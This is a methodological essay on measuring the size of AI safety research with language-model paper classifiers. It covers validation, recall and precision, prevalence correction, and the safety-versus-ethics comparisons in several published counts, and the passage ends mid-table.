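The most obvious advantage of using a language model is that it saves people time. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites an estimate that a person needs about 89 seconds to judge a paper from its title and abstract. At that speed, one person would need about 850 hours to judge the 34,528 papers that the model DeepSeek V4 Pro judged in the study for roughly $290.

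A prompt is also easy to change. If ETO decided to add privacy research to its definition of AI safety, it would have to relabel articles and retrain its classifier, while someone using a language model could edit a sentence in the prompt and rerun the program.

A language model can also give a reason for each decision, which helps readers find mistakes. For example, if the reason given for counting a paper as safety research is that it makes robots less likely to drop boxes, the prompt probably needs a clearer rule about ordinary reliability. But the reason given doesn't always reflect how the model made the decision. Models write their answers one piece at a time, and Huotala and colleagues point out that a model that gives its decision first may then contradict it when judging the separate criteria. It's safer to ask for the reasoning before the decision.

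The main risks are that small changes in wording can change the labels, and that a company may update or withdraw the model, so that nobody can repeat the count. It is also easy to skip testing, because a prompted model can label every paper without hand-labelled examples. Training a classifier requires such examples, and researchers can set some aside to measure its errors.

Many researchers skip validation. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label text for social science. Of the 85 that recommended using the models this way, 48 disregarded validation.

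### The count of 55,794 conference papers

The LessWrong count covers every paper that ICLR and ICML accepted for their main programmes from 2019 to 2026, and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. Its authors gave each title and abstract to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, which put the paper in one of the four classes described earlier. They then had each safety paper assigned to one of 17 topics and scored for centrality on a seven-point scale. The total appears to include all safety papers regardless of score, unlike Silva and Oduro's.

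| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| **All years** | **2,328** | **55,794** | **4.2%** |

Three-quarters of the safety papers are from 2025 and 2026, so the overall share of 4.2% describes the field today poorly. The missing NeurIPS papers probably affect the 2026 count of safety papers much more than the 2026 share, because the three conferences have had similar shares.

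The 25-fold rise since 2019 is unreliable because it starts from only nine papers. If the model missed another nine that year, the true rise was about half as large. Measured from 2020, the rise is only 12-fold. The fourfold rise between 2023 and 2025 is a better figure to quote because it is based on hundreds of papers.

Wrongly flagged papers are unlikely to explain the rise. The model flagged nine of 2,701 papers in 2019, so even if all nine were mistakes, its false positive rate was only about 0.3%. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it flagged in 2026 would be mistakes. The rate may have risen since 2019, because far more papers are now about language models, and a paper on making a chatbot more helpful is easier to mistake for safety research than one on recognising birds in photographs.

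Missed papers are harder to rule out. Some early safety researchers studied simple programs that learned to play games. A model used to find work on "frontier" systems may have missed their papers, which would make the rise look steeper than it was.

### How the share depends on the topics included

The 17 topics allow readers to test how much the result depends on the definition of safety.

| Topic | Papers | Topic | Papers |
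|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biological risk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
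| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Control research is the study of how to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study it.

The table below keeps the total at 55,794 and changes only which topics count as safety.

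| Topics counted as safety | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| All except interpretability | 1,671 | 3.0% |
| All except interpretability and alignment training | 1,214 | 2.2% |
| All except interpretability, alignment training and adversarial robustness | 916 | 1.6% |
| Only scalable oversight, dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, scheming and deception, control, and model organisms | 320 | 0.6% |

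The share falls by a factor of seven from the first row to the last, although the model's labels stay the same. Each step is defensible, because many people study how models work internally out of scientific curiosity, alignment training also makes commercial chatbots more pleasant to use, and some research on adversarial robustness is about image classifiers. The six topics in the last row are more directly about AI systems that people might fail to supervise or restrain.

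The 0.6% figure probably underestimates the work on that problem, because each paper is counted under only one topic. A paper that uses interpretability to catch a model lying may be counted under interpretability and not in the last row. Scalable oversight accounts for just over half of the 320 papers, and without it the share is 0.3%.

The 0.6% is also an average over eight years. If the six topics made up the same share of safety papers in 2026 as over the whole period, they accounted for about 1.1% of that year's accepted papers. The true figure may be higher, because the early years had almost no research on dangerous capabilities, scheming or monitoring.

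Removing topics can change the trend as well as the level. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, so leaving it out would lower the early shares the most and make the rise steeper.

### What the authors checked

The LessWrong count was published with its prompt, its code and the model's reasoning for each paper, so readers can look up any of the 2,328 safety papers and see why the model included it. The researchers revised the prompt until they thought it applied their criteria fairly, and they acknowledge that the boundaries between safety and research on hallucination, explainability and fairness are fuzzy.

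The post does not report a test on a random sample of hand-labelled papers, so it gives no precision or recall. It also reports no second run with another model or a reworded prompt. Revising the prompt does not replace such a test, because the prompt can end up fitted to the papers used to revise it. Readers can check the safety papers for false positives, but to find missed papers they would have to search the other 53,466.

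Publishing the decisions still lets outsiders point out errors, as happened with another forum project. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* began with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's Claude to pick out those clearly about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000. After a commenter suggested checking two websites where interpretability researchers publish, the compiler found that the database was missing two papers from one site and everything from the other.

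The compiler also switched from one version of Claude to a cheaper one partway through. That matters little for a reading list, but it could create a false rise or fall in a count of papers over time if one version labelled most of the older papers and the other most of the newer ones.

### Testing a model against human readers

Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026) ran the kind of test that the LessWrong count lacks. In *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, they studied agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals, such as cells or animals, and used a small language model to sort 22,936 abstracts into biology and other subjects.

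The three researchers first revised their prompt on 100 hand-labelled abstracts, until the model matched the human label on 94% of them. They then tested it on 300 more, half of which the model had labelled biology, and labelled these themselves without seeing the model's answers. Of the 150 papers the model had labelled biology, the researchers agreed on 142, a precision of 95%. But they also labelled as biology 16 of the 150 papers the model had rejected.

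At that rate, the 15,651 rejected papers would include about 1,700 missed biology papers. Recall was therefore only about 80%, and biology's true share was about 37% rather than the 32% flagged. The 94% score on the first 100 abstracts did not show that the count was too low.

Other researchers have found similar recall. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), which describes a tool for choosing studies for literature reviews, cites a combined analysis of 15 language-model systems. Their average recall was 81%, with a margin of error from 62% to 92%.

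All these scores treat the human labels as correct, but people often disagree with each other about abstracts. For *When AI Meets Science* (2026), five people labeled 911 abstracts to check a language model's labels. They agreed 79% of the time on which methods a paper used, and 75% of the time on whether those methods were AI. In *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026), two people and a model searched 199 abstracts for relevant groups of patients or volunteers. The model's F1 score was 82% against the first person's labels and 65% against the second's. The two people scored 69% against each other.

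### Are disagreements the model's fault?

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue that many apparent errors come from ambiguous texts or vague instructions. They gave 13 language models and three doctoral students the same instructions for 14 labelling tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a text concerned gun control. They measured agreement on a scale where zero is no better than chance and one is perfect.

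On the seven clearer tasks, the students' average agreement with each other was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with the students at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the seven harder tasks, the students' average agreement was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed most with each other on the texts that divided the students, and small changes to the prompt were most likely to change the labels of those same texts.

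When Nakamura and colleagues added better definitions and rules for mixed cases to one task, the students' agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved as well, but two small ones got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complicated. This is good evidence that researchers counting papers should write down how to classify the hard cases before they choose a model.

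It is weaker evidence that a model's labels are correct. The students had no training in the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so a practised team would probably have agreed more often. Matching human readers also means little when the readers barely agree with each other. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items in astronomy from the abstracts alone, and their agreement was 0.17 on a similar scale. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.20 to 0.71 and was always higher than agreement between any model and a human reader.

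Silva and Oduro's count and the LessWrong count gave similar shares for 2025, 6.4% and 6.1%. Both counts used language models and almost the same classes, and models that share much of their training data may misread papers in the same way. The similar results are therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than they would be if people had labelled the papers for one of the counts.

### Different models can give very different totals

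Huotala and colleagues tested models on papers that researchers had already accepted or rejected for 24 reviews of software engineering. The researchers had accepted 4,197 of the 34,528 papers, or 12.2%. The last column below is calculated from each model's precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Share the model would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 38% | 63% | 20% |
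| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 47% | 61% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 45% | 52% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 48% | 47% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 60% | 43% | 9% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro missed 53% of the relevant papers, but its total would have been almost exactly right because it wrongly accepted nearly as many as it missed. Given the same prompt, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version would have produced shares that differed by more than a factor of two. Someone who tried only one of these models could not have known whether its errors cancelled out.

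On a smaller sample, eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did only slightly better than seven older ones. Better models have come out since, but results varied more between reviews than between models. Models missed 34% to 58% of the relevant papers overall, while the average miss rate for individual reviews ranged from 18% to 85%.

These results are probably too pessimistic for a count of AI safety papers. Researchers had found the 34,528 papers by searching for each review's subject, so even the irrelevant ones were often close to it, whereas most papers at ICML are plainly not about safety. Some of the reviews also had criteria that nobody could judge from an abstract, such as the year of publication. The software engineering results are more relevant to the LessWrong count's harder decisions, which are about papers near a boundary, such as those on hallucination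 or explainability.

Rewriting the criteria helped Huotala and colleagues only a little. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), a study of why models make screening mistakes, also found that models are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. It advises against giving a model criteria without first revising them for that use.

Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, most of them about differences between groups of texts. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. A dishonest researcher who chose among the models and a few versions of each prompt could have found a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect.

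The risk was greatest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance. The rise in safety papers from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025 is too large to disappear with a modest change in the prompt's wording. But in the LessWrong count, rewording the prompt could easily reverse the order of dangerous capabilities, with 55 papers, and monitoring, with 53.

### A procedure for counting with a language model

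1. **Fix the model and the prompt.** Record the exact version, the settings and the date. A model that anyone can download is best, because its developer cannot change it halfway through the count. Pugh and colleagues used one, with its randomness setting at zero.
2. **Split the definition into separate questions.** For example, ask whether a paper studies advanced AI systems, and then whether its main aim is to prevent misuse. A program can combine the answers, and readers can combine them differently without rerunning the model. In Huotala and colleagues' tests, calculating the verdict this way made it only slightly less accurate.
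3. **Develop the prompt on one set of papers and test it on another.** At least two people should label the test papers without seeing the model's answers or each other's.
4. **Sample the rejected papers heavily.** If 1% of the 53,466 papers outside the LessWrong safety class belonged in it, the count would be missing about 535. A random sample of 150 rejected papers would probably contain only one or two of them. The sample should also cover early and late years separately, since the model's errors may change as the research does.
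5. **Rerun the count with reworded prompts and a model from another company.** A random subset of the papers is enough if the full run costs too much. Report the range of results and every combination tried, including the ones that gave inconvenient answers.
6. **Report doubtful papers as a range.** Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, first leaving out all the ambiguous texts and then including them all. If 40 of 1,000 papers are clearly about safety and another 20 could go either way, the share is between 4% and 6%. People should read the papers on which models disagree, plus a random sample of the rest, because models can also agree on a wrong answer.
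7. **Publish every decision.** Include the rejected papers, the model's reasons and the human labels, so that others can look for missed papers as well as false positives.

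## Comparing safety and ethics research in one count

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers. These similar totals reflect how they collected the papers, not the relative sizes of the two fields. For ethics, they took the complete proceedings of AIES (833 papers) and FAccT (937). Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and gathered another 1,397 from a list of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. They would have had more safety papers with a longer list and more ethics papers with a third ethics conference. The totals hardly matter for their purpose, which was to compare the topics that each field studies.

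To find out which field publishes more, researchers have to count both in the same corpus with the same method. Even then the comparison may be unfair, because the method can miss more of one field than of the other.

### How Roytburg and Miller counted both fields

Roytburg and Miller ran the largest count of this kind, collecting 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning or AI in general, five cover language processing, and three are specialist venues: AIES, FAccT and SaTML (a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning). The corpus includes workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials if they appear in the proceedings.

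They sorted the papers in three steps:

1. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field, and kept every paper that matched at least one.
2. They gave the titles and abstracts of these papers to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, eight at a time. The model decided whether each paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics, and they dropped those that contributed to neither.
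3. They divided each remaining paper's safety matches by its total matches. A paper that scores one is "pure" safety, a paper that scores zero is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed.

This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 (44.6%) are pure safety, 2,959 (45.9%) are pure ethics and 609 (9.5%) are mixed.

| Venue | Papers | Matched a keyword | Kept by the model | Share of matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
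| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 (7.2%) | 779 | 76% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 (5.8%) | 602 | 98% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 (5.6%) | 406 | 90% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 (12.8%) | 1,038 | 53% |
| Language-processing venues | 52,604 | 6,174 (11.7%) | 2,156 | 35% |
| AIES | 583 | 560 (96%) | 535 | 96% |
| FAccT | 890 | 843 (95%) | 814 | 97% |
| SaTML | 130 | 115 (88%) | 112 | 97% |
| **Total** | **102,329** | **11,831** | **6,442** | **54%** |

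The third column adds up to 11,746, which is 85 fewer than the total Roytburg and Miller give. The other totals are correct.

The number of safety and ethics papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, then fell to 1,275 in 2025. The corpus lacks the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which were not yet in the databases that the pair used, so the fall does not show that researchers lost interest.

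### Do the error rates fit the results?

Roytburg and Miller tested both the keywords and the model. The tests are in an appendix to their December 2025 preprint, but the published version leaves them out.

The keywords were tested on 225 papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on unrelated subjects. Recall was 90.7% for the safety keywords and 80% for the ethics keywords. Both figures are probably too high, because the safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords.

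The false positive rates were 41.3% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords. These rates are hard to reconcile with the table. The unrelated papers came from NeurIPS. If the ethics keywords match 56% of such papers, they should match at least 8,000 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers in the corpus, but only 1,970 matched any keyword.

The rates seem unlikely to include matches in papers from the other field, such as an ethics keyword in a safety paper. If they did, 56% would mean 84 matches among 150 papers. About 10 of those would come from the 75 unrelated papers if they matched at the 12.8% rate for NeurIPS as a whole, leaving 74 from the 75 safety papers. Almost every safety paper would then contain an ethics keyword, yet only 9.5% of the papers in the final set contain both kinds of keyword.

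Neither explanation works, so the test probably used a different keyword search from the main count. The test may have used longer texts or looser matching, or the list may have changed afterwards. Another reason to suspect a difference is that the printed list includes "testing" and "validation", which are so common in machine learning abstracts that a simple search would probably match far more than 5.8% of ICLR papers.

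The ICLR figures are also hard to reconcile with the NeurIPS figures. The model rejected only 11 of the 613 ICLR papers that matched a keyword. If its decisions were right, the keywords wrongly matched about 0.1% of the roughly 10,000 ICLR papers on other subjects. The model rejected 932 NeurIPS papers, which implies a false-match rate of about 6.5%. The two conferences publish similar research, so the same search shouldn't produce false matches 60 times as often at NeurIPS as at ICLR. Either the searches differed or the model accepted ICLR papers far more readily.

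The final shares are much closer, at 5.7% for ICLR and 6.7% for NeurIPS, so the model may have removed most of the extra matches at NeurIPS. But it could not recover any papers that a stricter search had missed at ICLR.

To test the model, two people checked 120 of its decisions, 40 each from ACL 2025 (a language-processing conference), NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2022. They agreed with each other on 111. One agreed with the model on 109, and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between the two people as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that figure is the raw agreement rate, 111 divided by 120. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If about half of the papers belonged in the count, it would be about 0.85, which is still high.

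This is good evidence that the model removed irrelevant papers well at those three conferences. It does not help with the ICLR puzzle, because none of the 120 papers came from ICLR. All 120 had already matched a keyword, so the test also could not detect relevant papers that the keywords missed.

### Testing the even split

Pure ethics papers outnumber pure safety papers by only 85, and this small gap depends heavily on the third step, where Roytburg and Miller based each paper's final label on keyword matches instead of the model's earlier choice between safety and ethics. The two labels can differ. For example, a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content is safety research by their definition, but if the abstract mentions "hate speech" and no other keyword, the paper's final label is pure ethics.

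Some keywords could reasonably be on either list. "Interpretability", "explainability" and "testing" count as safety, while "hate speech", "misinformation" and "copyright" count as ethics. "AI transparency" is a safety keyword but "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so a simple search would label any paper containing "AI transparency" as mixed.

The table below shows what happens to three invented papers when one keyword moves to the other list.

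| Invented paper | Keywords it matches | Original lists | "Interpretability" moves to ethics | "Hate speech" moves to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a language model does arithmetic | Interpretability | Safety | Ethics | Safety |
| Detecting hate speech in Tamil | Hate speech | Ethics | Ethics | Safety |
| Finding the source of a hiring model's bias against women | Interpretability, gender bias | Mixed | Ethics | Mixed |
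| **Pure safety / pure ethics / mixed** | | **1 / 1 / 1** | **0 / 3 / 0** | **2 / 0 / 1** |

The original lists split the three papers evenly. With the same three papers, moving "interpretability" makes all of them pure ethics, while moving "hate speech" instead leaves no pure ethics papers.

The effect on the real data would be smaller, because most keywords would stay where they are. For example, if all 344 explainability papers that Silva and Oduro reclassified went from pure safety to pure ethics, the totals would be 2,530 for safety and 3,303 for ethics. Ethics would then lead by 31% instead of 3%.

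The choice of conferences matters at least as much. AIES and FAccT supply 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while SaTML supplies only 112. If 80% of the AIES and FAccT papers are pure ethics and the rest are mixed, and every SaTML paper is pure safety, then removing these three conferences would leave 2,762 pure safety papers and 1,880 pure ethics papers. Safety would lead by 47%.

Another third of the papers come from the language-processing venues. Researchers there have long studied hate speech and misinformation, so leaving these venues out might lower the ethics count more than the safety count. This is uncertain because the same conferences also publish a lot of work on jailbreaking, which is a safety keyword.

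Safety would probably compare better with ethics if the count included the missing 2025 proceedings. The number of frontier safety papers in the LessWrong count doubled that year, so adding the missing ICML and NeurIPS papers could easily reverse ethics' lead of 85 papers.

Safety is also ahead by number of authors. Of the 20,690 authors in the final set, 9,634 wrote only pure safety papers and 7,264 wrote only pure ethics papers. Safety papers may have more authors each, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that more work goes into them.

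### Which field is larger?

Safety is probably now a larger field than ethics at the leading machine learning conferences. Which field is larger over the whole period since 2020 depends on the definition of safety and on whether the corpus includes the ethics conferences.

The best evidence for a recent change is Silva and Oduro's count, which classified papers in both fields by the same method. Safety research, narrowly defined, passed ethics research only in 2025, and its lead of 0.4 percentage points could come from classification errors. But its rise since 2020 is too large for such errors to explain.

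Their labels also show how much the even split depends on a broad definition of safety. They confirmed 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels on the papers in both counts. At those rates, about 2,400 of the pure ethics papers and about 780 of the pure safety papers would keep their labels, a ratio of three to one in favour of ethics. The calculation is rough because it ignores papers that would switch fields, and because the corpus lacks much of 2025, when frontier safety was growing fast.

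The LessWrong count already has the data for a better comparison, because it puts ethics and fairness papers in a separate class. The post gives yearly totals only for safety, but anyone could total the ethics class from its public data for each year from 2019 to 2026 and see when safety overtook it. This comparison would leave out papers from FAccT and AIES, where many ethics researchers publish.

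Stanford HAI's subtopic counts also use one method for both fields, but they don't show which field has more papers, because the papers on privacy and transparency could be counted as either safety or ethics.

The balance also varies with who does the research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with six American universities. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model put each of these papers in exactly one of eight classes.

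The classes include "alignment" and "ethics and bias". Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while universities had come to do almost all the research on ethics and bias. Counting only company papers would therefore make safety research look much larger than ethics research, while counting only university papers would narrow the gap or perhaps reverse it.

Strauss and colleagues' classes can't show whether safety or ethics has more papers overall, because one class combines privacy, which most counts treat as ethics, with attacks on AI systems, which most treat as safety or reliability. The corpus also puts ethics at a disadvantage. Unless a paper came from the websites of OpenAI or Anthropic, it had to mention a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" to be included. A study of bias in credit scoring or facial recognition might use none of these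 terms. The count would be hard to repeat, too, because Strauss and colleagues name three different OpenAI models as the one that sorted the papers.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Roytburg and Miller designed their count to measure collaboration, not size. They built a network in which two authors are linked if they have written a paper together. To keep the network from being too sparse, they included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the final set.

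The study found that 83.1% of ties were between authors in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for ties involving a safety author and 68.2% for ties involving an ethics author. The overall figure is higher than both because a tie between the fields counts against each field's figure but is counted only once in the total.

These results depend on the same keyword labels used to divide the papers. An author is pure safety if none of their papers matched an ethics keyword, and pure ethics if none matched a safety keyword. A pure safety author therefore cannot share a paper in the set with a pure ethics author, because every paper in the set matched at least one keyword, and a shared paper would have made one of them mixed. In a network of only pure authors, 100% of ties would be within one field.

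More than half of the authors in the network (2,328) are mixed. The three percentages are almost exactly consistent with every author being assigned to one field or the other, so Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each mixed author to the field with more of their keyword matches. Someone with six safety matches and five ethics matches would then count as a safety researcher, and moving one keyword to the other field could make them an ethics researcher.

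With two groups of about these sizes, roughly half of all ties would be between authors in the same group by chance, so 83.1% is a large excess. But some of that excess comes from the method, which labels authors by the papers they write together. Two people who have written only two papers, both with each other, will always have the same label.

Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks with the labels shuffled among authors. This shuffling breaks the connection between authors' labels and their joint papers, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1% is due to that connection. A fairer test would shuffle the labels among papers and then recalculate each author's label.

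They also measured how many co-authorship steps separate one author from another. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. They interpret the difference as evidence of a barrier between the fields.

The figures for pairs within each field make that interpretation less convincing. Within five steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety authors were connected, but only 15% of pairs of ethics authors. Two ethics researchers were less likely to be connected than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher. Ethics researchers may work in smaller, more scattered teams, which would make them harder to reach from anywhere in the network. After seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for same-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

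The finding that a few people connect the two fields has a similar problem. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, compared with 52.9% in the networks with shuffled labels. Most of this concentration would therefore probably appear between any two groups of authors in the same network. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the remaining top 1%'s share of these paths to zero, but it did the same in the shuffled networks.

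Roytburg and Miller also built a network that links two papers if they share an author. In this network, 71.2% of links were within one field, but only 46.5% of links involving a safety paper were to another safety paper. If every paper was classed as either safety or ethics, as the percentages again suggest, the other 53.5% were to ethics papers. The literature is therefore less divided than the 83.1% figure suggests, probably because some authors publish in both fields.

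Not everyone who writes a safety paper belongs to the AI safety movement. The LessWrong count searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them in about 600. In 2026, the figure was 150 of 954. The search missed some links, including about 10% of affiliations by the count's own estimate, but most of the growth in safety papers seems to come from researchers outside the movement. Their choice of co-authors is weak evidence about whether the safety and ethics communities are feuding, because they may not belong to either.

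People can also work on the same problems without writing papers together. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, one author read all 3,550 titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories from lists of risks and remedies. The pair highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including malicious use and changes in the data a system has to handle. The fields differed more in their methods. Ethics researchers often involved the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never did, and only safety researchers monitored models' written reasoning.

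Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to compare the meaning of the abstracts. They found that the two fields have become more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. They warn that part of the recent increase in similarity may come from researchers using AI to write, which could make abstracts in any two fields sound more alike.

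## Working out how far sorting errors move the total

A short formula relates a sorting method's error rates to the share of papers it flags. It can show when error rates don't fit the results, as with those Roytburg and Miller give for their keywords. When the error rates are sound, the formula can also be used to estimate the true share from the flagged share.

### The correction formula

Call the flagged share q, the true share t, the recall R and the false positive rate F. Papers that belong make up a fraction t of the corpus, and the method flags a fraction R of them. Papers that don't belong make up the remaining 1 − t, and the method wrongly flags a fraction F of those. Together they give the flagged share:

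q = Rt + F(1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (q − F) ÷ (R − F)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). A medical test misses some ill people and gives a positive result for some healthy ones, so the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

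In the earlier example of a conference with 1,000 papers, the program flagged 6% of them, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2.1%. The correction gives (6 − 2.1) ÷ (80 − 2.1), or 5%, which is the true share.

An equivalent version uses precision. The papers that the method flags correctly make up q × precision of the corpus, and they also make up Rt, so:

t = q × precision ÷ recall

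For the same conference, this is 6% × 67% ÷ 80%, again 5%. The flagged share is therefore exactly right whenever precision equals recall, even if both are low.

### Why small errors matter when the subject is rare

Suppose 2% of papers are about safety and a method has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The safety papers it finds make up 1.6% of the corpus, and its false positives make up 0.98%. The method therefore gives a share of 2.6%, and 38% of the papers it flags are not about safety.

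In this example, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point would add 0.98 points to the flagged share, while raising recall by one point would add only 0.02. Missed papers and false positives cancel out when the false positive rate is about 0.4%, and at any higher rate the flagged share is too high.

Pinterest has the same problem when it estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the true share is 0.1% and the false positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flagged items will be mistakes. One of their rules of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches a tenth of the reported share. For a paper count with a reported share of 6%, that threshold is 0.6%.

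Measuring such a low rate takes many unrelated papers. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In an earlier study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%. The estimate would be about 5.7% if the test had wrongly flagged nobody in that study, and below zero if it had wrongly flagged two people.

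Edwards and colleagues also give a formula for the variance of the corrected share, which measures how much it could vary by chance:

[q(1 − q)/n + t²R(1 − R)/m + (1 − t)²F(1 − F)/r] ÷ (R − F)²

n is the number of items the method sorted. The error rates come from m hand-checked items that belong and r that don't. When t is small, the term with F usually makes up most of the variance, unless r is very large. In the HIV example, it accounts for about four-fifths. The standard error is the square root of the variance and gives the typical size of the chance error. In this example it is 3.7 percentage points, which is more than the estimate.

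### Applying the correction to ETO

ETO's classifier had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of about 13% on its validation articles. If 2% of AI articles were about safety, a classifier with those rates would flag about 14% of all AI articles. Among the roughly 1.2 million AI articles ETO counted for 2017–2022, false positives alone would number roughly 155,000, but the classifier flagged only about 30,000 articles in total.

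Putting these numbers into the correction gives an impossible true share of −16%. As Edwards and colleagues explain, a result below zero means that no true share could have produced the observed share with those error rates. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in its study of how often reviewers of the same scientific paper make similar points. That is reasonable when a small sample has made the false positive rate look slightly too high. For ETO, however, a zero would suggest that nobody publishes safety research, when the problem is that the error rates don't apply.

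ETO measured those rates on articles that were probably harder than usual to sort. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by measuring error rates on random samples of the material whose share they want to estimate.

Precision also depends on how common the subject is. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 13% has a precision of 73% when 31% of articles are on the subject, as in ETO's validation set, but only 11% when 2% are.

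The table below shows what a flagged share of 2% could mean under different assumptions. The last column applies each correction to the 45,000 safety articles that ETO reported for 2018–2023.

| Precision | Recall | False positive rate | True share | Safety articles, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 80% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 41,000 |
| 40% | 80% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 22,500 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 45,000 |
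| 95% | 50% | 0.1% | 3.8% | 86,000 |

It's hard to say which row is closest, and any share from 1% to 4% is plausible. Recall may be lower in the corpus than in the validation set, because some validation articles came from safety conferences and workshops, where authors tend to state their subject plainly. A hospital's study of whether a diagnostic model works on blurry scans would be easier to miss. But the corpus also contains more than a million unrelated articles that the classifier could wrongly include. ETO warns readers about false positives but not about missed articles, so readers could conclude that the true share must be below 2%.

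### How changing errors create a trend

Error rates that stay the same every year can't create a rise, but they can make a real one look smaller. For each percentage point that the true share rises, the flagged share rises by only R − F points. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) illustrates this with two groups of documents and a classifier that has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. The classifier puts the average share across the groups at 9.5%, close to the true 10%, but it shrinks the gap between them from 8 points to 3.6. It would shrink a gap between two years in the same way.

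If error rates change between years, the count can show a trend even when the true number of papers stays the same. Suppose researchers develop a prompt using recent papers, so it works better on the vocabulary of 2025 than on that of 2023. Each year has 10,000 papers, 400 of them about safety. The false positive rate is 0.5% in both years, but recall rises from 50% to 80%. The count then rises from 248 to 368.

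| | 2023 | 2025 | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 4.0% | 4.0% | None |
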